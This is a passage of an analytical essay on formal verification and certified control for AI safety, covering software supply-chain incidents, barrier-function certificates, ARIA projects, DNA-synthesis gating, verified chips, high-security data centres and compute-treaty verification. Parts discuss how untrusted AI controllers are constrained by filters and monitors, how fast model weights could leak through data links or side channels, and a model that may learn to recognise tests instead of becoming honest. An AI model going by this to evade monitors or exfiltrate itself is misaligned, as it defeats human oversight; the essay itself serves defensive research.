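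Verified software leaves similar gaps. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) describes several incidents from a single week in spring 2026. Attackers got into Vercel, which hosts websites, through another company's AI tool that had too much access. The password manager Bitwarden released software with a backdoor because someone had compromised a component it depended on. KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency project, lost $292 million after attackers compromised a single outside verifier, which then signed a forged message. According to Runtime Verification, the code in each case ran as written, and the attackers exploited trust that nobody had thought to question.

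Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, argues that the remedy is to write specifications, because they force people to list everything the system trusts. This might have helped KelpDAO, since anyone who had to write "the money is safe provided this one verifier is honest" would probably have noticed the problem. It's less obvious that a specification would have helped Bitwarden, because a list of trusted suppliers doesn't show which one an attacker is about to compromise.

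How much displacement matters depends on what the attacker wants. A criminal who wants a ransom from anybody can skip a verified power station and attack a hospital, so the proof protects the power station without reducing crime. Someone who wants to black out a particular city has to find another way into the same grid. If the software used to be the easiest way in, the next easiest may be bribing an employee or breaking into a building, which an AI can't do ten thousand times in parallel as easily as it can try ten thousand network connections. Proofs should therefore do more to prevent deliberate catastrophes at well-chosen sites than to reduce the total number of break-ins.

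### The places that get protection last

Small organisations have had some protection because skilled attackers were rare. A team that could break into almost anything was unlikely to spend a month on a small town's waterworks. *Offense at Scale*, from the AI security company Irregular, calls this assumption "attacker scarcity" and warns that it may no longer hold, because AI makes the expensive parts of an attack cheap. Galois reports that attackers used Claude and GPT models to try to break into the water infrastructure serving Monterrey, Mexico, and the surrounding area, home to more than five million people.

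Defenders can use the same AI, but only if they have the money and the staff. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that lag behind in security, points out that theories in which defenders eventually win assume that defenders invest. If the attacker invests something and the defender invests nothing, the attacker has the advantage, however much the technology favours defence. Lohn notes that state, local and tribal governments run much of America's critical infrastructure, and that the systems are too numerous and varied to defend them all well. Lohn also lists bureaucracy and the need for reliability among the defenders' disadvantages. A hospital can't experiment with a new system on its patients' monitors, while an attacker whose program crashes can try again.

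Proofs are in some ways fairer than other kinds of security. An experienced security team protects only the organisation that pays it, but once someone has verified a widely used library, a hospital can use the same version as a bank at no extra cost. Lohn suggests that if expert-level AI becomes widely available, small organisations might become harder targets than large ones, since they have fewer systems to attack.

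But water utilities and hospitals also depend on equipment that hardly anyone else uses, such as a pump controller whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Banks don't use that controller, so verification done for them won't cover it. Someone would have to pay for it separately, and the people who most need it can least afford it. Funders who care about catastrophes could do a lot of good by starting with the equipment that commercial customers would leave until last.

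### Old flaws now and new flaws later

Much of the disagreement about whether attackers or defenders gain more comes from thinking about different periods. AI is now exposing flaws in decades of old code faster than people can install fixes. Later, most critical code might be verified, and attackers would have to rely on stolen passwords, deception and flaws in the trusted base. Proofs could strongly favour defenders at that point, even if AI favours attackers until then.

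A simple calculation shows how different the two periods are. Suppose critical software contains 1,000 flaws today, defenders remove a tenth of the remaining flaws each month, and programmers add 20 new ones. After a year 426 are left, after two years 264, and the number settles at 200, where removals and additions balance. If every new program came with a proof that it had no such flaws, 282 would be left after a year and 80 after two, and the number would keep falling towards zero.

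In the first year, most of the improvement comes from finding and patching old flaws, and verifying new code adds fairly little. In the long run, verification accounts for nearly all of the improvement. If the proofs ruled out only 70% of new flaws, the number of flaws would settle at 60, which might be more than a very capable attacker needs.

Defenders can also shorten the first period by verifying old code, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to do. But someone still has to install the verified code, and the operators of power stations and waterworks can rarely shut anything down. If they therefore remove a tenth of their remaining flaws each year instead of each month, they will need 22 years to remove 90% of the flaws they have today.

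## Certified control of power grids, laboratories and other physical systems

A controller for a power station or a laboratory, unlike a verified program, has to cope with weather, customers and worn-out parts, which nobody can describe completely. Its certificate therefore has to show that the system stays safe as long as these stay within limits that somebody has chosen.

The usual certificate for this is a barrier function. A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles where it should, while a barrier function shows only that it never goes where it shouldn't. It assigns a number to every state of the system and has to meet three conditions:

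1. The number is zero or less at the start.
2. The number is positive in every unsafe state.
3. Under the controller, the number can't rise above zero, whatever the disturbances do within their limits.

The system can then never become unsafe, because the number would have to become positive first.

### An incubator that must not overheat

Suppose a laboratory incubator starts at 20°C and must never reach 40°C. A thermostat reads the temperature once a minute. If the reading is below 37°C, the thermostat turns the heater on, and the incubator warms by 2°C over the next minute. Otherwise, it turns the heater off, and the incubator cools by 1°C. Draughts and warm samples can change each minute's result by up to 0.5°C in either direction.

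If T is the temperature, B = T − 39.5 is a barrier function:

1. At the start, B is 20 − 39.5 = −19.5.
2. In every unsafe state T is at least 40, so B is at least 0.5.
3. If T is below 37, the next reading is below 37 + 2 + 0.5 = 39.5, so B stays negative. If T is between 37 and 39.5, the next reading is at most 39.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 39, so B is at most −0.5.

The incubator therefore never reaches 40°C, however long it runs.

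The same function can restrain an untrusted controller. Suppose an AI replaces the thermostat, and a simple filter blocks any command that could make B positive. If the AI tries to turn on the heater at 38°C, the temperature could reach 38 + 2 + 0.5 = 40.5°C, so the filter keeps the heater off. The AI could still ruin the samples by letting them get cold, since the certificate covers only overheating.

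Suppose someone puts a tray of hot glassware in the incubator, which adds 1.5°C a minute. At 36.9°C the thermostat turns the heater on, and a minute later the temperature is 36.9 + 2 + 1.5 = 40.4°C. Even with the heater off, the incubator would warm by 0.5°C a minute. The proof is still correct, but it assumes that disturbances never exceed 0.5°C.

A certificate can also fail when the system is safe. If disturbances can reach 0.8°C, the temperature can get close to 39.8°C, where B is positive, but it can't reach 40°C. A different function, T − 39.8, would prove this. So, as *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) warns, failing to find a valid certificate doesn't show whether a system is safe.

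### Certificates for thousands of variables

For a system with thousands of interacting parts, such as a power grid, researchers train a neural network to act as the barrier function, then check that it meets the three conditions.

The check is difficult because the conditions have to hold in every state. Testing every combination of ten values per variable takes 100 tests for two variables and 10^1000 for a thousand, and still leaves the states between those values untested.

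*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) closes the gaps by dividing the possible states into small regions. In each region, a program calculates simple upper and lower limits on the network's output and on how fast it changes. If these limits show that the conditions hold, the program moves on, and if they show a violation, the certificate is wrong. Otherwise, the program splits the region in two and tries again. It verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in 145 seconds, while an older method ran out of time. A smaller network for another problem took 36 minutes and about three million regions. These are test problems, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart.

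*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) certifies far larger systems by considering only monotone ones, in which raising one quantity now never lowers any quantity later. In a simple model of motorway traffic, for example, adding cars to one stretch never leaves fewer cars on another. One simulation can then cover a whole block of states, because if the most crowded state in the block leads somewhere safe, so do all the others.

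Alavi and colleagues used this method to certify a network of 13,659 oscillators, connected like a standard test model of a power grid, in about 13 minutes. Two rival methods succeeded on a model of interacting populations with two variables, but neither finished within 12 hours with three.

The restriction to monotone systems rules out many systems, including the incubator. Without disturbances, an incubator at 36.9°C reaches 38.9°C a minute later, while one at 37°C falls to 36°C, so starting warmer can leave it cooler. The method also assumes that danger comes from having too much of something, but a grid's frequency can be dangerously low as well as high. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but their largest example was already monotone. That example is also a simulation of idealised oscillators, far from a real grid with storms and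 failing equipment.

### Models that are vague but not wrong

The 0.5°C limit and the range for the town's water use are both sound overapproximations, meaning they may include things that never happen but must include everything that can happen. Ammann argues that a safety proof needs only this kind of model.

A vaguer model can make certification impossible, though. If the engineers raise the limit to 1.5°C to allow for hot glassware, no certificate exists for this thermostat, because the incubator really could overheat. They would have to change the machine, perhaps by adding a fan, so that the incubator cools by 2.5°C a minute with the heater off, and fitting a weaker heater that adds only 1°C. The original barrier function would then work again, but a cold draught could remove heat faster than the heater supplies it, so the samples might get too cold.

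Somebody also has to find a limit that is true, and Dickson doubts that this is possible for most of the dangers people worry about. His best example is self-driving cars. Companies have spent heavily on them and lives are at stake, yet engineers can verify only properties of the cars' internal models, and no car comes with a guarantee that it won't crash. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees, which "remain challenging to construct", as a research goal.

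Omohundro replies that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter, and that each branch of engineering has formal models based on it. One commenter objected that engineers don't derive their models from the basic theory. Instead, the commenter said, they use different approximations for optical fibres and for friction, check them by experiment, and overbuild their machines to dampen effects the approximations leave out.

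The commenter thought this was fatal to formal verification, but overbuilding can also help make a model true. Thick insulation and a door that locks during experiments could keep temperature disturbances below 0.5°C, even if nobody knows all their sources. This is much harder for a car, because other people use the road.

### Noticing when the model is wrong

As with the town's water tank, a runtime monitor can compare the real system with the model and switch to a backup controller if the two differ.

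One reading a minute is too slow for the incubator, which went from 36.9°C to 40.4°C in one minute. If a monitor takes a reading every six seconds, the model allows a rise of at most 0.25°C between readings with the heater on. The hot glassware causes a rise of 0.35°C, so the monitor detects the problem at 37.25°C, even if nobody anticipated hot glassware. The backup then turns off the heater and opens a vent that removes 5°C a minute, which is enough to handle disturbances ten times as large as the model allows.

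Ammann describes a design that relies even more on the backup. The proof only has to show that, for the next couple of steps, the backup could still rescue the system, not that the main controller will keep it safe indefinitely. If the main controller might be about to put the system where the backup couldn't rescue it, the backup takes over first. The main controller can then be an AI whose long-term behavior nobody could verify.

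This is a good answer to part of Dickson's objection, because engineers don't need to foresee every disturbance. But the backup needs its own model and proof, as well as a safe state to aim for. An incubator can be left to cool down, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and shutting down a power grid may itself be the disaster the controls were meant to prevent. The monitor also depends on its sensors. If the thermometer always reads 5°C too low, the changes between readings will look normal, and the monitor won't detect that the samples are overheating.

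Systems subject to random disturbances need a different kind of certificate, such as a quantity that falls on average but may sometimes rise. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) extends monitoring to these certificates.

### What ARIA's application projects produced

ARIA funded teams to try certified AI in energy, supply chains and clinical trials. Ammann hopes such applications will be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year as mature products, but they have not yet reached that target.

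The energy project, SAGEflex, concerns the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that Britain expects to connect to its grid. Small changes in when they use power could do the work of several large power plants, but there are too many for a central computer to schedule. A group of AI agents could learn to coordinate the devices. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, grid operators have not adopted this approach because it lacks safety guarantees.

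PSAL Oxford's project page, *ARIA SAGEflex*, lists two main outputs: a method for coordinating large numbers of devices within the network's limits, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help stabilise the grid by adjusting how much power their chips use. The team doesn't describe either as certified.

PSAL Oxford also cites an International Energy Agency estimate that flexible demand could save $270 billion in network costs worldwide by 2040. That estimate covers flexible demand in general, so certification deserves credit only for the savings from flexibility that operators would refuse to adopt without it.

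A certificate could also make the grid harder to attack. A million car chargers drawing 7 kilowatts each use 7 gigawatts, so an AI that could switch them all on at once might destabilise the grid. A certified limit on how quickly total demand can change would prevent this whether the AI was hostile or just badly trained, provided that it couldn't bypass the controller. (The certificate doesn't cover software flaws that would let it do so.)

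The start-up HASH runs the supply-chain project, SAILS. ARIA reports that HASH's team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do. In *HASH* (2026), an interview ARIA published in June, the start-up's leaders explain that a process with ten steps on paper may have 50 steps and 20 branches in practice. Company data often leave out the most important decisions, because only experienced staff know about them. HASH's leaders also say it can take people a long time to discover that they mean different things by "model" or "specification".

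This supports Dickson's claim that building the model is harder than proving things about it. But interviews can gradually uncover what staff know, so this obstacle is less fundamental than the difficulty of simulating a human body. HASH was still running pilots in mid-2026 and hoped to work with companies in chemicals, defence and food production.

Lindus Health (2025), which runs clinical trials, announced the third project, a collaboration with computer scientists at Oxford to build safe and reliable AI for designing trials. It made the announcement at the start of the work, and the best evidence about what is feasible comes from outside ARIA.

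*StatClaim* (Manathunga, 2026) presents a language for writing a trial's plan as a program. Lean can then check statistical claims about the plan, such as that a useless drug has at most a 5% chance of appearing to work. The proofs depend on stated assumptions, and in the clinical-trial example Manathunga could express only part of a published plan.

Rules about who may join a clinical trial are harder to formalize reliably. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) had two AI agents interpret such rules independently and found that trivial shortcuts could pass verification. For instance, a specification might admit anyone who "meets criterion 3" without defining criterion 3. A program that repeats the phrase would satisfy that specification but could still admit the wrong patients.

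Dalrymple told ARIA that one reason for turning to cybersecurity was that feedback comes much faster in information technology. After the change, ARIA considered extending a few existing projects that had made exceptional progress. HASH also works on the wider programme's interface, so ARIA's tools may still use some of what HASH learned about supply chains.

ARIA originally expected the programme's success to depend on showing that its gatekeeper worked in a safety-critical domain. None of the three projects has reported a certified AI running a real grid, supply chain or trial. But ARIA cancelled the second phase before anyone could attempt it at full scale, so the lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence that it can't be done.

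### A machine that refuses to make dangerous DNA

DNA synthesis machines make DNA to order for research and medicine. Tegmark and Omohundro want these machines to operate only when given a proof of safety, so that nobody could use one to make a dangerous virus that an AI had designed.

Hatfield-Dodds used this example to argue that reality is too complicated, and too much of it unknown, for such proofs. Dickson says that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes of an unusually simple cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a year contains about 26,000 periods of 20 minutes. Simulating a whole body for a year would therefore take nearly 10^18 times as much work, even if human cells were just as simple.

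A commenter on Dickson's essay compared this to proving that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server. A programmer can prove that a program does what it should by reasoning about that program alone, but proving that it never harms anything else would require a model of everything else.

Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had always meant for a biosafety board to draw up a list of approved sequences. The machine would only have to prove that it makes nothing else, not work out which sequences are safe. But their paper was easy to misread, because it also proposed that AI systems for biochemical design shouldn't produce anything unless it was provably safe for humans.

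The approved list makes the problem much easier, because comparing two sequences requires no biology. It also blocks any new sequence by default. DNA has four letters, so there are 4^200, or about 10^120, possible sequences of 200 letters, and even a list of a billion would include almost none of them. A machine with a list of forbidden sequences would be just as easy to verify, but it would let through any dangerous sequence that nobody had listed.

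Ammann's proposal falls between predicting harm and keeping a list. Under it, a virus counts as dangerous if any of its proteins might help it enter a human cell, so there is no need to predict how ill the virus would make someone. If the virus has 10 proteins and human cells have 3,000 kinds of protein on their surface, there are 30,000 pairs to check, which is far more manageable than simulating a whole body.

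This is a sound overapproximation if the check never misses a dangerous pair. It would also flag harmless viruses, including some useful in gene therapy. Ammann therefore adds a second stage. Scientists would develop treatments for the flagged threats, and machines would not make anything for which no treatment was possible. She admits that all this is currently too difficult.

| What the machine would have to establish | Feasible now? | What it would protect against |
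|---|---|---|
| The sequence can't harm people | No | Almost any harmful order |
| The sequence isn't on a forbidden list | Yes | Orders for known dangers |
| The sequence is on an approved list | Yes | Known and new dangers, if the list is right |
| The virus can't enter human cells | Not yet | New viruses that infect people |

The hard part of Ammann's version is guaranteeing that the check never misses anything. A prediction that is right 99.999% of the time would be excellent for ordinary research, but if a hostile AI could test a million dangerous designs against it, about ten would pass. Dickson also notes that DNA can cause harm without being part of a virus, and Ammann's check wouldn't cover such DNA.

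The approved list is the most practical version that would also stop new threats. It would work best against a rogue AI or a criminal who could reach the machine only over the internet. Someone with physical access might tamper with the machine, and Dickson asks how anyone would know that the one in front of them matched the one in the proof. Older machines would still work without a list. The proof would show only that the machine obeys the list, so people would still have to trust the board.

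Researchers would bear most of the burden. A biologist who tests fifty new designs a week would need fifty approvals, and a board that approved designs without examining them would provide little protection. If the board examined each design properly, many laboratories would want to keep their old machines.

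## Certified chips, AI data centres and agreements between rivals

Dickson asked how anyone would know that the DNA machine in front of them matched the one in the proof, and the same question applies to computer chips. Every guarantee about software assumes that the processor works as its designers intended. Chips also run AI, so if engineers could prove enough about the chips and programs in an AI data centre, a government might be able to protect a powerful model from theft, or show a rival that it had kept a promise about training AI. Either might take only a small amount of verified engineering and could affect who holds advanced AI.

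### What a proof about a chip covers

Proofs about processors usually show that the circuit design conforms to the instruction set, the published description of what each instruction must do. For the instruction that adds two 64-bit numbers, the circuit must give the right sum for all 2^128 pairs of inputs, or all 2^256 pairs if the numbers are 128 bits long.

Müller, Nadeem and Drechsler, in *Scalability Matters*, make this manageable for the arithmetic unit of a RISC-V processor by extracting and verifying the circuitry for each instruction separately. They show that for every basic instruction the effort grows only polynomially with the width of the numbers. Doubling the width squares the number of possible input pairs, but if the effort grew quadratically, for example, it would only quadruple. The method worked in practice on an open-source design at 32, 64 and 128 bits.

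An arithmetic unit is only a small part of a chip. A commenter on Andrew Dickson's essay says that chip designers often use proofs for the smaller parts, but still have to test the larger design on random inputs. Even one part can be slow to verify. The commenter cites a proof that took 7.5 hours of computing to show that a circuit divides correctly.

Another kind of theorem states that a chip keeps data separate. Suppose one partition of the chip holds a secret key and another runs a stranger's program. If every possible program would get exactly the same results whatever the key, then no information about the key reaches the program's partition.

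This covers only what the mathematical model includes. If a multiplication takes three clock ticks when a bit of the key is 1 and one tick when it is 0, the stranger can time the chip and work out the key. Engineers could add clock ticks to the model, but the chip also gives off heat and radio waves. A forum discussion, *Is anyone working on formally verified AI toolchains?*, lists hardware problems that can defeat proven software. They include Spectre, in which a processor leaks data while guessing which instructions come next, and Rowhammer, in which reading one row of memory repeatedly flips bits in a neighbouring row. A proof about a design also can't show that the factory followed the design or nobody tampered with the chip afterwards.

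### A chip designed by AI agents

In the summer of 2026, one person with consumer AI subscriptions directed AI agents to design a small RISC-V processor, then sent it off for manufacture. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) reports that the project took five weeks and also produced a verified compiler. Hickey never reviewed a proof, and no human wrote any of the circuit code.

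The proofs cover only part of the chip. Of the 902 one-bit storage cells in the first design Hickey submitted, 288 (32%) came from circuits that Lean had checked. The other 614 came from code the agents wrote in Verilog, an ordinary hardware language. Lean couldn't check some later stages because nobody had published a general tool for translating Verilog into Lean. For those stages, Hickey relied on programs that search for an input on which two versions of a circuit differ. Three agents each built one of the project's checkers, and the checkers disagreed twice.

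Hickey has decades of experience with formal methods, so this shows what an expert can do with AI, and most people would find it harder. Hickey also calls the design modest. The revised chip has 11,212 logic cells, and even if each contains twenty transistors, a leading AI chip has hundreds of thousands of times as many transistors.

Companies have begun working on larger targets. In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, Alcides Fonseca reports that the AI company Harmonic is using its agent Aristotle to verify hardware as well as software. Another company, SF-Tensor, is describing PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's chips, in Lean so that it can prove programs for those chips correct. Theorem and Anthropic have proved that a sandbox built on xv6, a small teaching operating system, keeps programs isolated.

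The Keystone project, funded by ARIA, is building verified software that serves language models to many customers at once. A flaw in this software could leak one customer's data to another who shares the same chip. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that the software is unusually easy to specify, because a model computes its next token by a precise mathematical function. A proof would show that the software computes this function correctly, whatever the model writes.

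To secure a whole AI data centre this way, people would need a verified compiler, operating system and chip. Compilers are furthest along, since CompCert has had a proof for years. Some pieces of Linux have proofs, such as its version of zlib. None of these projects covers a whole commercial AI chip. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) limits its case study to access control in one module of an open-source AI accelerator, and lists reliable ground truth for judging AI's work as an unsolved problem.

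### A data centre built around one-way links

One design tries to protect AI without verifying all of this. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, introduced a scale of five security levels for protecting model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained AI. Level 5 is meant to defend against attackers such as the most capable governments. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes these attackers as institutions whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, and requires only that the defences could plausibly thwart their top-priority operations.

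RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes Level 5 facilities that only run models trained elsewhere. Strict partitions separate the parts of the system. Some links are data diodes, which physically carry data in one direction only, such as an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. Formally verified protocols govern how data crosses between partitions. Each component has as few features as possible, which also leaves less to verify.

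The data centre still has to send out answers, and a data diode that lets them through would also let through stolen pieces of the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, is 8 trillion bits. A hacker who controlled an outgoing link that carried 10 million bits a second could send out the whole model in about nine days. At 10,000 bits a second, it would take 25 years. A proof that the link never exceeds the lower rate would therefore help a lot, even if the hacker controlled everything behind the link. But 10,000 bits a second is only about 600 tokens a second, enough for roughly a hundred people reading answers at once.

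RAND accepts that such a facility would be inconvenient, with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that protecting research secrets from the same attackers could also require isolated buildings, intensive staff vetting and separate supply chains.

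RAND says people could build these data centres now with proven technology, and recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes. Until someone builds one and lets experts attack it, as the red team attacked the HACMS helicopter, there will be less evidence that the whole is secure than that its parts are. The requirements also depend on human judgment. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides about designing an AI data centre to withstand government attackers, Comer and Young (2026) note that only subject-matter experts could refine the general requirements accurately.

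A more serious limitation is that a foreign government that can't break into the secure facility can try the data centre where the company trained the model. Researchers there have to change the software all the time, so it can't be frozen, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* accordingly calls for standards that allow for updates and productivity. Proofs don't secure the supply of parts either. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that the American government map data centres' supply chains and discourage companies from buying the components in China.

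*AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field, ranks the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that proofs can secure large parts of the vulnerable components but can't eliminate all the risk. That seems true of RAND's design, which could help significantly if someone reckless would otherwise get hold of a dangerous model through theft, but would protect a reckless owner's model equally well.

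### One training run, from sensor to certificate

Verified data centres might also help rivals trust each other. Suppose countries A and B agree that neither will train a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A wants to show that it has complied without revealing its model, its data or its customers' questions. Combining the monitoring scheme in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* with zero-knowledge proofs, the check could go like this:

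1. B's inspectors count the chips in A's data centre and install network taps, which record the data going to and from the chips.
2. For each record, B receives a signed hash, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the record. A keeps the record itself.
3. A declares that it trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this comes to 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations. A says the chips spent the rest of their time answering customers' questions.
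4. A produces a zero-knowledge proof that it has records matching all the hashes, and that the training they describe adds up to less than 10^25 operations.
5. B picks some records at random. For each one, A has to prove that the computation it declared really gives the recorded output.
6. B runs a checker on the proofs. If they pass, B learns that the statements are true and nothing else about the records.

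The fifth step is there because A could label training as customer service. Suppose the data centre can do 5 × 10^25 operations in the period covered. To break the limit, A would have to mislabel more than 4 × 10^24 operations, or 8% of the total. If B picks 60 records of equal size, its chance of missing every mislabelled one is at most 0.92^60, which is less than 1%.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain why the last step can take only seconds. Most of the work in AI is adding up long lists of products. A method called sumcheck lets B confirm a sum of 2^30 (about a billion) terms in 30 short rounds. In each round B sends a random number, and A must reply with a simple formula that fits its previous answers. If the claimed total is wrong, A is overwhelmingly likely to contradict itself, because it couldn't know the random numbers when it made its earlier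 replies.

Most of the computation goes into producing the proof. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning, for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, takes two to four minutes on one chip, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving every step of a 100-day training run on the same hardware would take about 274 years. If the site's work is divided into a million records, proving 60 of them would take as much computing as running 60,000, or 6% of the site's total work. That might be tolerable for an important treaty. But the proof systems that Xia and colleagues measured convert models to whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic, while AI is usually trained in floating point, so the results might not match the records exactly.

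The first choice in the monitoring proposal is to rerun the selected computations. A would put those records into a secure physical computer, which B would have to trust to report accurately and A would have to trust to reveal nothing more. Rerunning them takes about as much computation as producing the original 60 records. Another option is a chip that signs a report of what it ran. This is fast, but B would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is harder if the manufacturer is in country A.

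### What still needs an inspector

Mathematics protects the steps from the hashes onwards, but a false record can still have a valid hash, so the earlier steps depend on people looking at buildings and equipment. Someone has to confirm that the inspectors found all the chips at the site, that the taps are on the right cables and that nobody has replaced them with fakes.

A might also get data out past the taps, for instance by making the site's power use rise and fall in a code. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* suggests tolerating a few thousand bits a second of such leakage, because blocking all of it would cost much more. At 5,000 bits a second, A would need about 51 years to send out the trillion-parameter model, but it could send 54 megabytes every day, which is plenty for instructions or research notes.

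MIRI assumes that A will cheat only if it's unlikely to get caught. This reverses the usual problem in security, since B needs to catch A only once. A commenter on Naci's forum post about the scheme, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, doubted that this made defence so much easier. Another asked whether A could still train a model across several data centres, since data leaving one might go to unmonitored chips. That commenter suggested requiring every hash that leaves one monitored site to match a hash that arrives at another.

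None of this helps if A has a data centre that it hasn't declared. The zero-knowledge proof covers only the records whose hashes B has, and B has none from a site it doesn't know about. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the difficulty of verifying negative claims among the main challenges for agreements on AI.

How easily A could hide a site depends on the limit. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. To do 10^25 operations in 100 days, A would need about 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, which would fit in an ordinary industrial building. For a limit of 10^27, A would need 290,000 chips and 400 megawatts, about the output of a medium-sized power station. B would be much more likely to notice the larger site from satellite pictures, electricity use or chip sales.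 More efficient chips would make either site easier to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) included a question for experts about using information from data centres' suppliers to find secret sites.

A could also obey the limit and still get a more capable system. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that developers can use more computing when running a model in place of computing in training, for example by letting the model think for longer. As this gets more efficient, a limit on training achieves less, and rivals would also have to monitor each other's use of models. The paper describes certificates for individual outputs as increasingly important but still in need of research.

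### Whether assurance can produce agreement

Better verification addresses only some of the reasons countries refuse to agree. Suppose a country scores 4 if it and its rival both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only the rival races. If racing alone scores 3, the country's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. At 50%, it expects 2 from holding back and 2.5 from racing, so it races. At 90%, it expects 3.6 from holding back and 2.9 from racing, so it holds back. In this case, B's hashes and inspectors could change the country's choice by making it more confident that its rival will hold back.

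If racing alone scores 5, a country gains by racing no matter how much it trusts its rival. Verification can still help if the rival would respond to cheating by racing too. If the rival has a 50% chance of noticing in time, cheating scores 3.5 on average, which is less than the 4 from holding back. But a government that expects to win the race may prefer racing even if its rival races too, in which case more accurate sensors won't change its mind.

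Difficulty with verification has limited agreements between rivals before. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water left out underground tests, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on inspections. Both governments already wanted some kind of ban, though, and it's much less clear that today's governments want a limit on AI. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* that foreign policy experts agreed on almost nothing except that nobody is prepared to govern the AI that could be coming. ARIA's programme has concluded that timely agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

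So a better proof system can't be expected to produce a treaty. There is still a good case for developing one early, because governments might change their minds quickly after a serious accident, and inspectors, taps and secure computers would take years to prepare. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that the United States use its existing talks with China to prepare verification measures, so that cooperation remains possible later.

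## Research judgment and strategic advice that no proof can certify

A government deciding whether to sign a treaty limiting AI would want good advice, but no proof could show that the advice was good. The same is true of much AI safety work, such as deciding which research to fund or what an experiment means. There are four reasons a proof can't certify such work, and some are easier to get around than others.

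### Why some work has no certificate

Sometimes nobody can write down what a correct answer would be. Suppose researchers train a model in a new way, and afterwards it lies in 2% of test conversations instead of 10%. They want to know whether it has become more honest or has just learned to recognise tests. A program can check the two percentages, but nobody has a formal definition of honesty for a proof to use, and more computing power wouldn't supply one. Some mathematical problems, such as counting all the ways to satisfy a long list of conditions, have answers that seem very hard to check, but mathematicians can say exactly what a correct answer is.

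Other answers depend on facts that the people asking don't know. Suppose a rival has moved troops to the border, and a government asks an AI whether to mobilise. Mobilising costs £10 billion whatever happens. Doing nothing costs nothing if the troops are on an exercise and £100 billion if they invade. If p is the probability of an invasion, doing nothing costs £100p billion on average, so mobilising is better whenever p is above 10%. An AI can easily prove this, but ministers who disagree about whether p is 5% or 20% will still disagree about whether to mobilise. The calculation also leaves out the chance that mobilising provokes the invasion.

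Feedback can also arrive too late. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open safety problem, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines the score as the share of a gap that was closed, where the gap runs from how well the weak supervisor did alone to how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. But that quick result came from small models, and it didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale ones. The test on the larger models mattered more and came later, and for a dangerous enough model it could come too late to prevent a disaster.

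Most of the value of research may lie in choosing which question to study. Suppose a foundation can fund one of three programmes: verifying operating systems, detecting deception in neural networks, or working out how AIs would bargain with each other. Even if an AI could certify every theorem in all three, they wouldn't show which programme would reduce the danger most.

Someone may eventually write a missing specification. Cryptographers spent decades defining secure messaging, and Google DeepMind could then prove theorems about Signal. Spies and sensors can discover some of the unknown facts. Late feedback is harder to speed up, since, as Anthropic points out, more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. A specification for which questions are worth asking seems furthest away, because it would need a formal account of what people care about.

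### How much faster a project can go

Suppose a fraction f of a project's time goes on work that an AI could do with a certificate, and this work becomes instant. The rest takes as long as before, so the project speeds up by a factor of at most

1/(1 − f).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If the certified work becomes only ten times as fast, the factor is 1/(1 − f + f/10).

| Share of time certified (f) | Speed-up if that share is instant | Speed-up if it is ten times as fast |
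|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |

Time spent writing specifications counts as uncertified work. If half of a project is programming, and specifying the programs takes a fifth as long as writing them did, the project becomes about 1.7 times as fast (1/0.6), instead of the 2 times it would be if specifying took no time.

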